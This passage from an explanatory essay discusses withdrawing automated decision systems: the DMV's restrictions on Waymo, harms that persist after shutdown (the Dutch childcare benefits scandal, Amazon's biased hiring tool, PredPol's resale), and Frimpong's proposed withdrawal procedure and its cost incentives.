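The DMV could also take a smaller step than it took against Cruise. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), adopted that April, it can limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive. Waymo was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California by September 2025, so suspending the whole service would have affected far more people. Passengers can still ride on ordinary streets, although trips may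 take longer.

The ban stays in place until Waymo fixes the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo has to prove that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but the DMV hasn't published a timeline. The burden of proof is on the operator, as it was for Makena's owner, but unlike that company, Waymo can't keep operating during the dispute, so delay doesn't help it.

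### What remains after a shutdown

A system can keep hurting people after it stops running, especially if it made decisions about them. *AI Debris* (Frimpong's 2026 paper) sorts what may remain into six kinds:

- lost public trust
- unclear responsibility for repairing the damage
- lost staff skills
- contaminated records
- work routines that still assume the system exists
- unresolved harm to particular people

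The evidence for them is uneven.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best documented case. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to pick out possibly fraudulent benefit applications. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk and disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The authority had made many of them repay tens of thousands of euros.

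Switching off the algorithm didn't cancel those debts or undo the bankruptcies that followed. Amnesty International, which Frimpong cites, reported more than 1,600 cases in which youth protection services removed children from affected families. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. *The Fall of an Algorithm* puts compensation at €30,000 per family, but government reports from 2021 show that fewer than half of recognized victims had received payments by then.

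These effects are well documented, but the algorithm didn't cause all of them alone. Officials decided whom to pursue, and harsh repayment rules turned small mistakes into large debts. It is also unclear from the number of children removed how many would have stayed at home if the authority had never accused their parents. The case shows that harm to particular people, public distrust and disputes over compensation can continue for years after a system has ended.

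Frimpong's other example, an Amazon hiring tool, is mostly conjecture. Amazon developed the tool from 2014 to 2017. It learned from past applications, most of them from men, and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon dropped it after failing to fix the bias, although a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. Frimpong suggests that Amazon's recruiters might have absorbed some of the tool's biases and kept applying them, but admits that there is no evidence of this, because nobody independently audited the tool and Amazon published no review.

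Neither example includes evidence of lost skills, contaminated records or leftover routines. All three are plausible, but an organization that has just withdrawn a system has little reason to look for them, so the lack of evidence doesn't show how common they are.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* gives firmer evidence that most owners who abandon a deployed system don't reopen the cases it affected. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody rescreened rejected résumés or reopened closed child welfare investigations. Britain was an exception in 2020, when exam boards replaced grades assigned by an algorithm with grades based on teachers' assessments. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others who had lost care got nothing.

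A product can also stay on sale after one city withdraws it. PredPol's maker renamed itself Geolitica and went on selling to other police departments. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and continued to maintain versions of the software. A withdrawal criterion in one city's contract would not have affected any of this.

Frimpong proposes a withdrawal procedure that starts by defining the trigger and the threshold. The operator would then preserve the system's records, check what it had changed, compensate people and name an official responsible for the remaining risks. Frimpong doubts that many organizations would adopt the procedure voluntarily, since they would be writing down evidence against themselves. Frimpong suggests that regulators or large customers should require it, with some legal protection for operators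 that report their failures honestly.

Such duties could also make a withdrawal criterion harder to honor. Suppose switching off a benefits model costs an agency $1 million and also obliges it to reopen 10,000 old decisions at $500 each. Withdrawal now costs $6 million, so the agency has a much stronger reason to find that the model is still just below its error limit. The duty to reopen decisions should therefore begin when the agency discovers the errors, whether or not it keeps the model.
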